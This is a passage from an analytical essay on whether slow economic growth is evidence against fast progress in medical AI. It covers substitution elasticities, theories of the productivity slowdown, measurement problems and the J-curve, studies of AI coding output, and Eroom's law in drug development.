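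That average is probably too high. An estimate's size should not depend on its margin of error, but Gechert and colleagues found that less precise estimates tended to be larger. This suggests that researchers were less likely to report small or statistically insignificant results. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods, such as comparing industries instead of countries, lowers it to 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval extending up to 0.6. Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of better methods is partly subjective, but the 0.5 average doesn't depend on that choice and is also well below 1.

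In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) instead started from data on individual factories. They added up two responses to a change in costs: each factory changes its mix of machines and workers, and production moves between factories that use different mixes. They estimated σ at 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole.

Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, a business can use more of them for the tasks they already do and also give them new tasks. Estimates for capital and labor include both responses, while σ between tasks includes only the first, so Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Charles Jones is an author of both papers. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from infinitely productive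 cognitive work from 19 to 50 percent.

Estimates for capital and labor are also only indirect evidence of how customers choose between finished products, which is what σ measured in the two-sector example. The value of that σ depends on how broadly we define a product. An AI-designed drug and a similar one designed by chemists can be close substitutes, with a σ well above 1, while medicine and housing are poor substitutes. AI-designed drugs could therefore take over most of the drug market even as drugs as a whole shrank as a share of the economy.

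Past estimates of how easily machines replace labor may be a poor guide to new technologies. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, point out that a business often has to pay a fixed cost to train or adapt an AI system for a task. That cost matters little for a task the business performs a million times a year, but it can rule out AI for a rare one. In their model, how easily AI replaces labor therefore depends on training costs and the scale of each task. If training became much cheaper, AI could replace labor in many more tasks, and estimates based on older machinery would not reflect the change.

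Substitution may also become easier over long periods as people invent alternatives. Baumol acknowledged that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and raised productivity spectacularly. A study of concert audiences before the invention of recording would have found no such substitute. But assuming that machines will eventually be able to replace people in everything is just as risky as assuming that substitution will stay difficult. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory* argues that predictions of human obsolescence rest almost entirely on the first assumption, which hides large differences between tasks, industries and workers.

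Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the data behind Jones and Tonetti's work end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. It also argues that σ will stop mattering once people no longer perform the tasks that limit output. The formula partly supports this, because the gain in GDP grows without limit as the cost share of the infinitely productive tasks approaches 100 percent. But land and energy would still be scarce, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. σ would then still matter, because it would measure how well the economy could manage with limited energy.

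The objection is also weaker for a single sector. However good medical AI becomes, most of the economy's tasks lie outside medicine, and the lower σ is, the more those tasks limit how much progress in medicine can add to GDP.

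## Whether the causes of the slowdown reach every sector

Whatever slowed the economy may also be slowing medical progress. If so, slow growth is indirect evidence against fast medical progress, even though a small sector's own gains barely affect total growth. The strength of this evidence depends on what caused the slowdown.

### A test for a common cause

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that useful discoveries are running out in every field. If they are, growth has a 90 percent chance of being slow and medical AI has a 10 percent chance of advancing fast. If they are not, growth has a 30 percent chance of being slow and medical AI has a 50 percent chance of advancing fast. Before looking at any growth figures, this person should give fast progress in medical AI a probability of 30 percent, the average of 10 and 50.

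The person then learns that growth is slow. The probability that discoveries are running out rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent, and the probability of fast progress in medical AI falls to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 percent.

Suppose instead that the possible cause is strict limits on housebuilding. As before, there is a 50 percent chance that the limits exist, and the chance of slow growth is 90 percent if they do and 30 percent if they don't. Slow growth again raises the probability that the limits exist to 75 percent. But the limits don't affect drug research, so medical AI has a 30 percent chance of advancing fast whether or not they exist, and slow growth doesn't change that chance.

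Evidence for one explanation also makes the other less likely. Suppose limits on housebuilding make slow growth 90 percent likely whether or not discoveries are running out. Someone who learns that the limits exist should then return to their earlier estimates of 50 percent for a shortage of discoveries and 30 percent for fast progress in medical AI. Finding a cause that acts only in housing therefore weakens the case for treating slow growth as evidence of slow progress in medicine.

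### How much of the slowdown the sectors share

Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, estimated how much of the American slowdown was common to all sectors. They divided the private economy into 16 sectors and split each one's long-run trends in TFP and labor into a part shared with the other sectors and a part specific to it. After removing business-cycle effects, they found that GDP growth averaged 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1966 and 1.8 percent from 2001 to 2018. Sector-specific trends account for about three-quarters of the long-run changes in growth. About a third of the variation in the economy's TFP trend is common to all sectors.

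Construction lowered the trend growth rate of GDP by about 1 percentage point between 1950 and 1980, and durable goods lowered it by almost 2 points between 2000 and 2018. These sectors produce about 5 and 13 percent of value added, but their effects are large because they make the buildings and equipment that other sectors use. When their productivity growth slows, investment goods become more expensive than they would have been, and every sector adds capital more slowly. Foerster and colleagues calculate that this can make a sector's influence on GDP growth three times as large as its share of the economy.

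The result makes a single common cause less likely but does not rule it out. A common cause such as a growing scarcity of discoveries could slow chemistry in one decade and electronics in another, and the model would classify both declines as sector-specific. The result is better evidence against a shock that hit all industries at once, such as the 1973 oil crisis.

### Opportunities that come only once

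Cowen's explanation combines causes that differ greatly in how many sectors they affect. Reason's review of the book, *Not So Stagnant*, notes that the low-hanging fruit included free land, technological breakthroughs and "smart but uneducated kids". Free land mattered for farming and housing, but running out of it does not slow laboratory research. The Cato Institute reviewer complains that Cowen presents no data on the price of land.

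The slowdown in schooling gains affects more sectors, because every industry hires educated workers. A country can raise the share of its young people who finish high school from a tenth to nine-tenths only once, and afterwards the average worker's education improves more slowly. This slows growth mainly because the workforce improves more slowly, so it would hold back medical AI only if the field ran short of trained people.

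Of the three causes, only the shortage of technological breakthroughs could plausibly have slowed medicine directly. But Cowen makes an exception for the internet, so he must think that a field can escape the general shortage. His claim about breakthroughs is therefore a reason for some pessimism about a field chosen at random, but for much less about a field where researchers can already see rapid progress.

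Gordon's account similarly rests on the idea that the greatest improvements could happen only once. A city that has connected every house to clean water and electricity cannot gain as much by doing it again. This is a persuasive explanation of why growth would slow as the effects of electricity and the combustion engine wear off, but it applies only to those inventions. A newer technology has its own period of rapid gains, which may come early or late and be large or small. Gordon's record of slower medical progress since 1970 is direct evidence about medicine, so it should count for more than any inference from GDP.

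Gordon calls the other obstacles to growth "headwinds". Slower gains in education affect growth through the workforce, as in Cowen's account, while retirement and inequality mainly affect household incomes. Public debt could slow medical research if governments cut research budgets to pay for it, but this link is much weaker than the one between a shortage of discoveries and medical research.

### Ideas that are getting harder to find

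The best evidence for a cause that reaches nearly every field comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2020. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of researchers is measured as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. If that number doubles and the technology keeps improving at the same rate, research productivity has halved.

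| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | TFP growth | 1930s–2000s | −5.1 |
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8 |
| Corn | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −9.9 to −6.2 |
| Soybeans | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −7.3 to −4.4 |
| Wheat | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −6.1 to −3.3 |
| Cotton | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | −3.4 to +1.3 |
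| Cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −5.1 to −0.6 |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968–2011 | −7.2 to −3.7 |

The ranges come from counting research more narrowly or more broadly. For crops, the narrow count covers plant breeding, and the broad one adds work on pesticides and herbicides. For diseases, the narrow count covers only publications on clinical trials, and the broad one covers all publications. Research productivity fell in every row, except for cotton when research is counted broadly. It also fell for new drugs, by 3.5 percent a year. Marginal Revolution's *Is research productivity declining in China and Germany?* (2020) reports that Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the analysis with firm data from those two countries and found a decline there too.

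A field with falling research productivity can still advance very fast if enough additional research goes into it. So even if falling research productivity is common to many sectors, slow growth is not necessarily bad news for medical AI. Computer chips, which are also in the table, improved by about 35 percent a year throughout the period, and the industry kept up that pace by raising its research effort 18-fold.

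Chips also needed less additional research for each advance than most technologies do. Bloom and colleagues measure this with β, the approximate percentage by which research productivity in a field falls when its technology improves by 1 percent. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip therefore lowered research productivity by about 13 percent, while a doubling of the economy's TFP would lower it by about 90 percent. Research productivity in chips fell quickly only because the industry went through so many doublings.

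Medicine has no comparable estimate, because Bloom and colleagues measure its progress in years of life rather than in percentage growth. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then began to fall, so a field may pass through a period in which discoveries become easier. By 2006, each clinical trial publication was associated with just over one year of life saved per 100,000 people, down from more than eight in 1985.

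The growing difficulty of finding ideas does not explain the timing of the slowdown very well either. Research productivity in the American economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. A 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than 2. Much of the fall happened while the economy was still growing quickly. In this framework, growth slows when research effort stops rising fast enough to offset falling research productivity. Bloom and colleagues mention slower growth of research inputs only as a possible contributor to the recent global slowdown.

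Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the premise in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead linked patents to Census Bureau records of all American private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021, and examined two steps separately.

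In the first step, from research to patents, the number of patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period, even when only breakthrough patents are counted. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research typically obtained 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained 4.8 percent more. The second step, from patents to growth, shows no weakening either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link was at least as strong in recent years as in earlier ones.

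The decline in firms' growth after 2002 was in the part that their own patents and other characteristics do not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas, and they mention regulation and market structure as other forces that affect growth. Their result is therefore consistent with a cause outside firms' own research that is shared across sectors, but it does not establish one, because a slump in a few large industries would also lower the average across firms.

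Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because many useful discoveries are never patented, possibly including the ones that matter most for growth. A patent on a drug that fails also does nothing for a cancer patient, so for medicine the fall in years of life saved per trial matters more than the rise in patents. Together, the two studies support some pessimism about medical research, but they do not show that the economy's slowdown and medicine's difficulties have the same cause.

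### Rules that hold back large sectors

The economist Eli Dourado argues that the main obstacle to growth comes after invention. In housing, land-use rules limit what people can build. Energy and transportation projects face similar barriers, and better software does not remove them. Dourado once expected the internet to end real estate agents' control of home sales, but it did not. If politics and law limit output in the largest sectors, computers can improve for decades without adding much to total growth, and Dourado expects the same of AI.

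Dourado's explanation applies only to certain sectors, including health care. Dourado cites a report by the health news site STAT that the cost of a clinical trial rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry. Dourado thinks AI could contribute most to medicine by bringing drugs to market more cheaply.

Trial costs limit how many molecules reach patients, but they do not prevent an AI program from predicting how a protein folds or proposing a molecule that binds to it. Dourado's argument is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that medical AI will bring a rapid increase in new treatments, but a poor reason to doubt rapid progress in drug design.

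J. Storrs Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?* makes a related argument about energy. Hall claims that regulation and lawsuits stifled innovation in industries that use a lot of energy, and Bayesian Investor, comparing his explanation with Cowen's, finds decent evidence for this claim. Hall's explanation would account for why aircraft and power stations improved slowly while computers, which met less resistance, improved quickly.

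But growth slowed across the rich world, so regulation could explain the whole slowdown only if many governments had tightened their rules at about the same time. Foerster and colleagues found a large drag from construction, which fits Dourado's account, but their method can't separate the effect of building codes from the effect of a lack of better building methods.

### Uneven progress as a cause

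In the explanations so far, the fast sector is an exception to the slowdown. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) proposes that the gap between fast and slow sectors is part of the cause. An industry often needs several of its suppliers to improve before it can develop a better product. Carmakers had rapidly improving software and sensors, but a practical electric car also needed a battery that stored enough energy for its weight. Once lithium-ion batteries provided that, manufacturers could build drones and mass-market electric cars.

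In their model, better technology from any supplier raises an industry's chance of innovating, but with diminishing returns. Moderate improvements in two inputs help more than a large improvement in only one. Innovation is therefore slower when progress is more uneven across suppliers, even if the average rate of progress is the same.

They tested this on 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, and on a broader set that added 42 other industries from 1987. For each five-year period, they compared an industry's TFP growth with the average and the variance of TFP growth among its suppliers, weighting each supplier by its share of the industry's purchases. The variance measures how far suppliers' growth rates spread around the average. Their basic estimate for manufacturing is:

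industry's TFP growth = 0.81 × suppliers' average TFP growth − 0.74 × variance of suppliers' TFP growth + other factors

For example, suppose a supplier that provides 10 percent of an industry's inputs raises its TFP by 50 percent in five years, while the other suppliers do not improve. The suppliers' average TFP growth is 5 percent, which adds 4.1 percentage points to the industry's own TFP growth. The variance of their growth is 0.0225, which subtracts 1.7 points. The industry gains 2.4 points from its fast supplier, but it would have gained 4.1 if every supplier had improved by 5 percent.

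The variance of total factor productivity (TFP) growth across manufacturing industries has roughly tripled since the mid-1970s, in large part because TFP grew faster in computers and electronics than in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a doubling of the variance is associated with about 0.9 percentage points less TFP growth, half of the 1.8 percent by which the average manufacturing industry raised its TFP over five years. They estimate that productivity in American manufacturing would have grown twice as fast from 1997 to 2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level.

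If this is right, fast sectors and stagnation occur together for a reason, so slow growth is not evidence against a fast sector and might even be weak evidence for one. The outlook for medicine is more mixed. Drug manufacturing is on their list of industries whose slow progress held back others, and makers of surgical and medical instruments are among the industries most harmed by uneven progress among suppliers. An excellent program for designing molecules would improve only one of the inputs a drug company needs.

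A shock such as a jump in energy prices could hurt an industry and some of its suppliers at the same time, creating a correlation without any bottleneck. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues used only the part of suppliers' TFP growth that they could predict from TFP growth in the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The estimated effect of variance hardly changed (−0.90 instead of −0.88), though the European figures predict American ones only weakly. They found a similar pattern in patents, where prices and purchases play no part. They still describe their magnitudes as "suggestive but far from definitive".

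Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, are more skeptical. They write that the manufacturing data behind the main result differ greatly from other productivity data and do not show the well-known changes in growth after the early 1970s, mid-1990s and mid-2000s. When they repeated the analysis with better data for broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers appeared, if anything, to help growth. Data for broad industries could hide some bottlenecks, since a slow battery maker is averaged in with the rest of electrical equipment. Still, because the result changes sign with the data set, it is not a secure basis for explaining a half-century slowdown.

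The theory leads to a prediction that Gordon's does not, which could eventually settle the matter. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the researchers as expecting "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" if lagging industries catch up, a forecast they call "perhaps even rash".

### One stagnation or many

Some critics think the search for a general cause is a mistake. José Luis Ricón, in *The Great Stagnation: A misleading narrative*, accepts that TFP growth has slowed but finds no date at which progress slowed across technology as a whole. Batteries and solar panels have kept improving, and methods for sequencing the genes of single cells have appeared since 2009. Even if a single event around 1970 slowed the economy, it might have damaged the link between science and production without harming science. Ricón recommends studying each problem separately.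 Flying cars, for instance, depend on the weight of batteries, the noise of propellers and the rules for taking off in cities, which have little to do with why cancer is hard to cure.

One reply is that steady progress can require more and more research. Bloom and colleagues agree that chips and crops kept improving, but argue that each year's improvement took more research than the last. Another reply is that a chart of battery prices doesn't show how many similarly important technologies nobody invented. Ricón concedes that truly new breakthroughs might have become rarer and that this is hard to measure.

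The second reply changed the mind of Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology who had at first rejected the stagnation thesis. Its supporters seemed to him to be setting aside computers, the field where progress was happening, and then complaining that the rest had slowed. He expected progress to move from one field to another, because new technologies usually improve quickly and then level off.

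Crawford then drew up a timeline of major inventions in manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transportation, medicine and information. Fundamental advances transformed all six between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries. By Crawford's count, only information has gone through a comparable revolution since about 1970. Passenger aircraft fly no faster than they did then, nuclear power never replaced most other energy sources, and cancer and heart disease are still the leading causes of death.

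The count of revolutions depends on judgment. Dividing "information" into computing, telecommunications and media would give three recent revolutions, and Crawford admits that container shipping and genetic engineering are close candidates. But the timeline makes the disagreement with Ricón smaller than it first appears, because both accept that some technologies advanced rapidly after 1970 while the economy's productivity growth slowed. Crawford takes stagnation to mean fewer revolutions at the same time, so there could still be a very fast one in medicine.

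Crawford suspects that different sectors share some causes of the slowdown. Centralized research funding, cautious regulators and public fear could all slow genetic engineering as they slowed nuclear power. If so, they could slow medical AI too, mainly at the stages that depend on public money or official approval. But Crawford also took the rapid success of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 as a sign that a revolution in biology might be near.

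## Gains that productivity statistics miss or record late

Measured growth may also be slow because statisticians fail to count some improvements, or because a technology that already works well may need years of reorganization before it raises output. In either case, even a large sector could advance quickly without raising measured growth much.

### How a price index can hide output

Nobody can add laptops to haircuts directly, so statisticians divide what customers spend on each product by a price index:

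real output = sales ÷ price index

Suppose laptop makers sell $100 million of laptops in each of two years and use the same labor. The laptops get better, so the price of a given level of performance falls by 10 percent. Output in first-year prices has then risen to 100 ÷ 0.90 = $111 million. If the official price index misses half the improvement and falls by only 5 percent, recorded output is 100 ÷ 0.95 = $105 million. Labor productivity then appears to grow by 5 percent instead of 11. If laptops make up 2 percent of the economy, the error lowers the economy's measured growth by about 0.1 percentage points.

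Entirely new products can cause larger errors. The American consumer price index added video recorders and cell phones about a decade after they appeared, so it never recorded the roughly 80 percent fall in their prices before then (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf 2016, *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*).

Errors in price indexes can make a sector that sells mainly to other businesses appear to grow more slowly than it does, even when the growth rate for the whole economy is correct. Official indexes have substantially understated the fall in microprocessor prices, and therefore the output of chipmakers. But computer makers buy those chips, so the same error makes them appear to use fewer inputs than they do, which overstates their productivity. If the price index for finished computers is right, the two errors cancel out in the economy's total.

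GDP includes the advertising that pays for a free search engine but not what a search is worth to the user. Byrne and colleagues think this value mostly belongs outside GDP, because people who browse the internet at home are using their own free time to produce something they enjoy, as they do when they watch television or play soccer with their children. Better websites benefit them without making businesses more productive.

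In government and other activities without market prices, statisticians largely estimate output from the cost of inputs. If an office processes twice as many applications with the same staff, this method records no productivity growth at all. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government and nonprofit organizations out of its business productivity figures for this reason, but GDP includes them. (Health care has measurement problems of its own.)

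### Whether mismeasurement explains the slowdown

A constant measurement error cannot explain a slowdown. American labor productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. If the figures missed 1 percentage point of growth every year, the true rates were 3.8 and 2.3 percent, and growth still fell by 1.5 points. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the error grew, and it was already large in the 1990s. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed the consumer price index for Congress, estimated then that missed quality improvements in new goods were worth at least 0.5 percent a year.

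The official price index for information technology investment fell by about 6 percent a year during the boom of the 1990s and early 2000s but by only 1 percent a year afterwards, which gives some reason to suspect that measurement errors grew. Byrne and colleagues recalculated growth with better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software, and added rough corrections for internet access, online shopping, globalization and the fracking of oil and gas. These changes raised growth after 2004 but raised it more in 1995–2004, so the slowdown in labor productivity became slightly worse. Computer hardware prices were somewhat less accurate in the later period, but the United States made much less hardware by then, so the errors had less effect on GDP. The slowdown in TFP, about 1¼ points a year, hardly changed.

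Growth also slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, including manufacturing, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade. The slowdown did not come from a shift of spending toward poorly measured services. Byrne and colleagues recalculated TFP growth with every industry's weight fixed at its 1987 level and got almost the same result. The Baumol effect therefore contributed little to this slowdown.

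*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016) estimates how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion (15 percent) higher, or $8,400 per person. The version published in 2017 raises the estimate to $3 trillion or more.

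Syverson first compared countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 rich countries, from an average of 2.58 percent a year to 1.38 percent. If uncounted digital products were responsible, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that used or produced more digital technology. Syverson found no relationship between the size of the slowdown and either the share of households with broadband or the technology sector's share of the economy.

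The second comparison used published estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Estimates based on demand for broadband ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion in 2015. Valuing the hours people spend online at the average after-tax wage gives a much larger estimate, $842 billion of new surplus since 2004, but this is still less than a third of the missing output.

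Third, Syverson looked at the industries that produce digital technology. Their real value added rose from about $855 billion in 2004 to $1.4 trillion in 2015. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their value added would have risen to $4.1 trillion, nearly five times its 2004 level.

The last comparison was between two measures of the same economy, total spending and total income. If companies were paying workers to make free products, income should have exceeded spending. It did, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap opened in 1998, while productivity was still growing fast, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

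Syverson does not regard any of these comparisons as decisive alone. Together with the recalculation by Byrne and colleagues, they make it very unlikely that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown after 2004. Its role in the slowdown of the 1970s is less certain, because that slowdown was concentrated in poorly measured industries, as the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out.

Tests on this scale also cannot rule out unrecorded progress in a single sector. An unrecorded gain of $50 billion would have been less than 2 percent of the missing output Syverson estimated, but it would have been a 14 percent improvement in a sector with sales of $360 billion, about 2 percent of GDP at the time.

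### Why a new technology can take decades to raise productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Businesses had been buying computers for years, but productivity was growing at little more than half its early postwar rate. The mismatch became known as the Solow paradox.

The economic historian Paul David proposed an explanation based on electricity. People first use a new technology as a direct replacement for the old one, and only later find ways of working that the old one did not allow. For example, a factory owner could replace a steam engine with a large electric motor and leave everything else in place. Giving each machine its own motor let the owner arrange the machines in the order of the work, but required redesigning the factory.

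*Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (American Economic Association, 2017) quotes Syverson as saying that productivity grew slowly for two decades during electrification, accelerated for a decade, slowed again and then accelerated a second time.

Computers followed a similar path at first. American labor productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year in 1974–1994 to 2.8 percent in 1995–2004. Byrne and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration to companies that reorganized around information technology. Retailers and their suppliers, for instance, used it to cut inventory, waste and staff. Solow's remark was accurate when he made it in 1987, but computers were raising productivity growth within about ten years.

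The precedent also has limits. The productivity revival from computers lasted only a decade, and in 2017 Syverson was still waiting for a second wave. Electricity and computers both succeeded, and looking only at them leaves out the many inventions that had little effect at first and never had much later.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how reorganization can distort measured productivity. A company that adopts a major new technology also has to train its staff, redesign its processes and develop new products. This work creates something valuable, but national accounts often record the labor that went into it without counting the result as investment.

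Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of goods a year. Over four years, it assigns some of them to reorganize its operations. Each year a worker spends on this lowers the company's output by one unit that year and raises it by 0.2 units in every later year.

| Year | Workers reorganizing | Goods produced | Change in measured productivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
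| 1 | 5 | 95 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 91 | −4.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 93 | +2.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 100 | +7.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 106 | +6.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 106 | 0.0 |

In year 2, for example, 90 workers produce 90 units, and the five worker-years of reorganization from year 1 add one more unit. Statisticians see 100 paid workers and 91 units of goods, so measured productivity is 9 percent below its starting level. By year 5 it is 6 percent above that level, so a graph of measured productivity over time is shaped roughly like a J.

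Correct accounts would show no change in TFP at any point. In year 2 they would count the ten units of new reorganization as output, for a total of 101. They would also count the earlier reorganization as an input contributing one unit, so total inputs would also be 101. By year 5 the company produces 6 percent more goods, but the increase is a return on an earlier investment. The official figures wrongly record it as TFP growth because they never included that investment.

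Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the effect for research, software and computer hardware. After their adjustment, American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Adjusted TFP therefore grew about 4 percent more than official TFP over those 13 years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is about a quarter of the 1¼-point slowdown. The J-curve probably explains less than that quarter, because the 11.3 percent gap suggests that the official figures also understated growth before 2004.

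The effects of AI were small but growing in the 2018 estimates. Most companies still seem to be at an early stage of adoption. Fleming cites a Census Bureau survey from April 2026 in which 19.8 percent of American firms had used AI in some part of their business in the previous two weeks. Among large companies outside the technology sector, fewer than 6 percent had integrated it deeply into their processes in 2025, while 48 percent had a project at an advanced pilot stage. If the J-curve holds, AI will at first lower such companies' measured productivity. American productivity growth has nevertheless risen since 2019, so any drag from AI has been too small to prevent that.

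### More code, but few extra releases

Software is a good place to look for delays because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit", groups commits into a "pull request" for colleagues to review, and then publishes a new version of the program, called a "release".

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compares how their output changed. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with agents that write code alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work alone.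 But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that each stage still requires, such as reviewing, testing and combining changes. They fitted a model of these stages to the results for the earliest tools and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human work done there. Jones and Tonetti assume a higher elasticity, 0.3, between tasks across the economy. But the model is highly simplified, and the newer agents raised output at the middle stages by more than Demirer and colleagues' model predicts, apparently because these agents also do some of the work there.

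More releases also do not always lead to more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not increase either. The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be helping most.

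*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines that kind of work among 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal in the tenth month. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the paper attributes an increase of about 50 percent to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected all developers at once, which may or may not have involved AI.

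The main constraint moved from writing code to checking it. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded by relying on automated review, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses many kinds of defects. He and colleagues did not measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

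He and colleagues found that output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and rose further with accumulated use, a pattern they compare to the delayed payoff from computers. Demirer and colleagues disagree about the cause. In their data, the gains from one popular agent rose sharply when its maker released a better model, which suggests that the increase came from better technology rather than from users' learning. He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after new models appeared, but by then so few developers worked without AI that the comparison was imprecise.

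The disagreement affects forecasts. If most of the gain comes from learning and reorganization, today's tools will keep raising output for years even if they stop improving, whereas if most of it comes from better models, further gains depend on further technical progress.

In either case, the small rise in releases is not a measurement error. A commit is an intermediate step, so it should not count toward GDP as a finished product. If review limits how much software reaches customers, productivity statistics that show only a small gain are accurate.

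### How far these explanations can excuse slow growth

Suppose someone gives even odds to fast progress in a large sector, and slow measured growth is 90 percent likely without such progress and 10 percent likely with it. On seeing slow growth, they should lower their probability of fast progress to 10 percent. This assumes that the figures record gains fully and promptly. If gains are missing or recorded late, slow growth might be 90 percent likely even with fast progress, and seeing it should then leave the probability at 50 percent.

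If there is an even chance that gains are missing or late, slow growth has a 50 percent probability under fast progress and 90 percent without it. The probability of fast progress then falls from 50 percent to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9) = 36 percent. If the gains would certainly be missing or late, the probability of fast progress stays at 50 percent. Mismeasurement and delay can therefore cancel the evidence that slow growth provides against fast progress, but they cannot raise the probability of fast progress above the initial 50 percent. Raising it requires direct evidence from the sector, such as a fall in the price of a standard computation.

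Delay can also explain weak productivity growth only for a limited time. If delay is the cause, companies should be spending heavily on training and reorganization now, and their output should rise later. Electrification took about two decades to raise productivity growth, so a few slow years are weak evidence about a new technology, but thirty would be hard to explain by delay. Anyone who attributes weak TFP growth today to the J-curve should also discount some of the strong growth that follows, because the same unmeasured investment will inflate it.

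## Medical AI: from faster discovery to better health

The direct evidence on medical AI comes from drug development and hospitals. A medical advance improves people's health only after passing through a long series of stages, from an idea in a laboratory to routine use. So far, AI has sped up the early stages much more than the later ones.

### Eroom's law

Drug research was becoming less productive long before modern AI. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026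 review, puts the total decline at about 80-fold.

The decline has since slowed or stopped. In a chapter for the OECD, Scannell says some measures clearly improved after 2010, but only modestly compared with the earlier fall. The FDA approved 20 novel drugs in 2005 and 46 in 2025, according to Charles River Laboratories, which runs laboratory tests for drug makers. But Deloitte estimates that the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. It puts the return on research spending at 7.0 percent in 2025, or 2.9 percent without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, so the recovery depends heavily on one class of drugs.

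Eroom's law is surprising because the tools of drug research improved enormously over the same period. Scannell's examples include DNA sequencing, X-ray crystallography, computer-aided design and high-throughput screening, in which robots test large numbers of molecules. Many of these tools became orders of magnitude cheaper. The fall in the cost of sequencing after 1990 did not bring the large increase in new drugs that someone who knew about it in advance might well have predicted.

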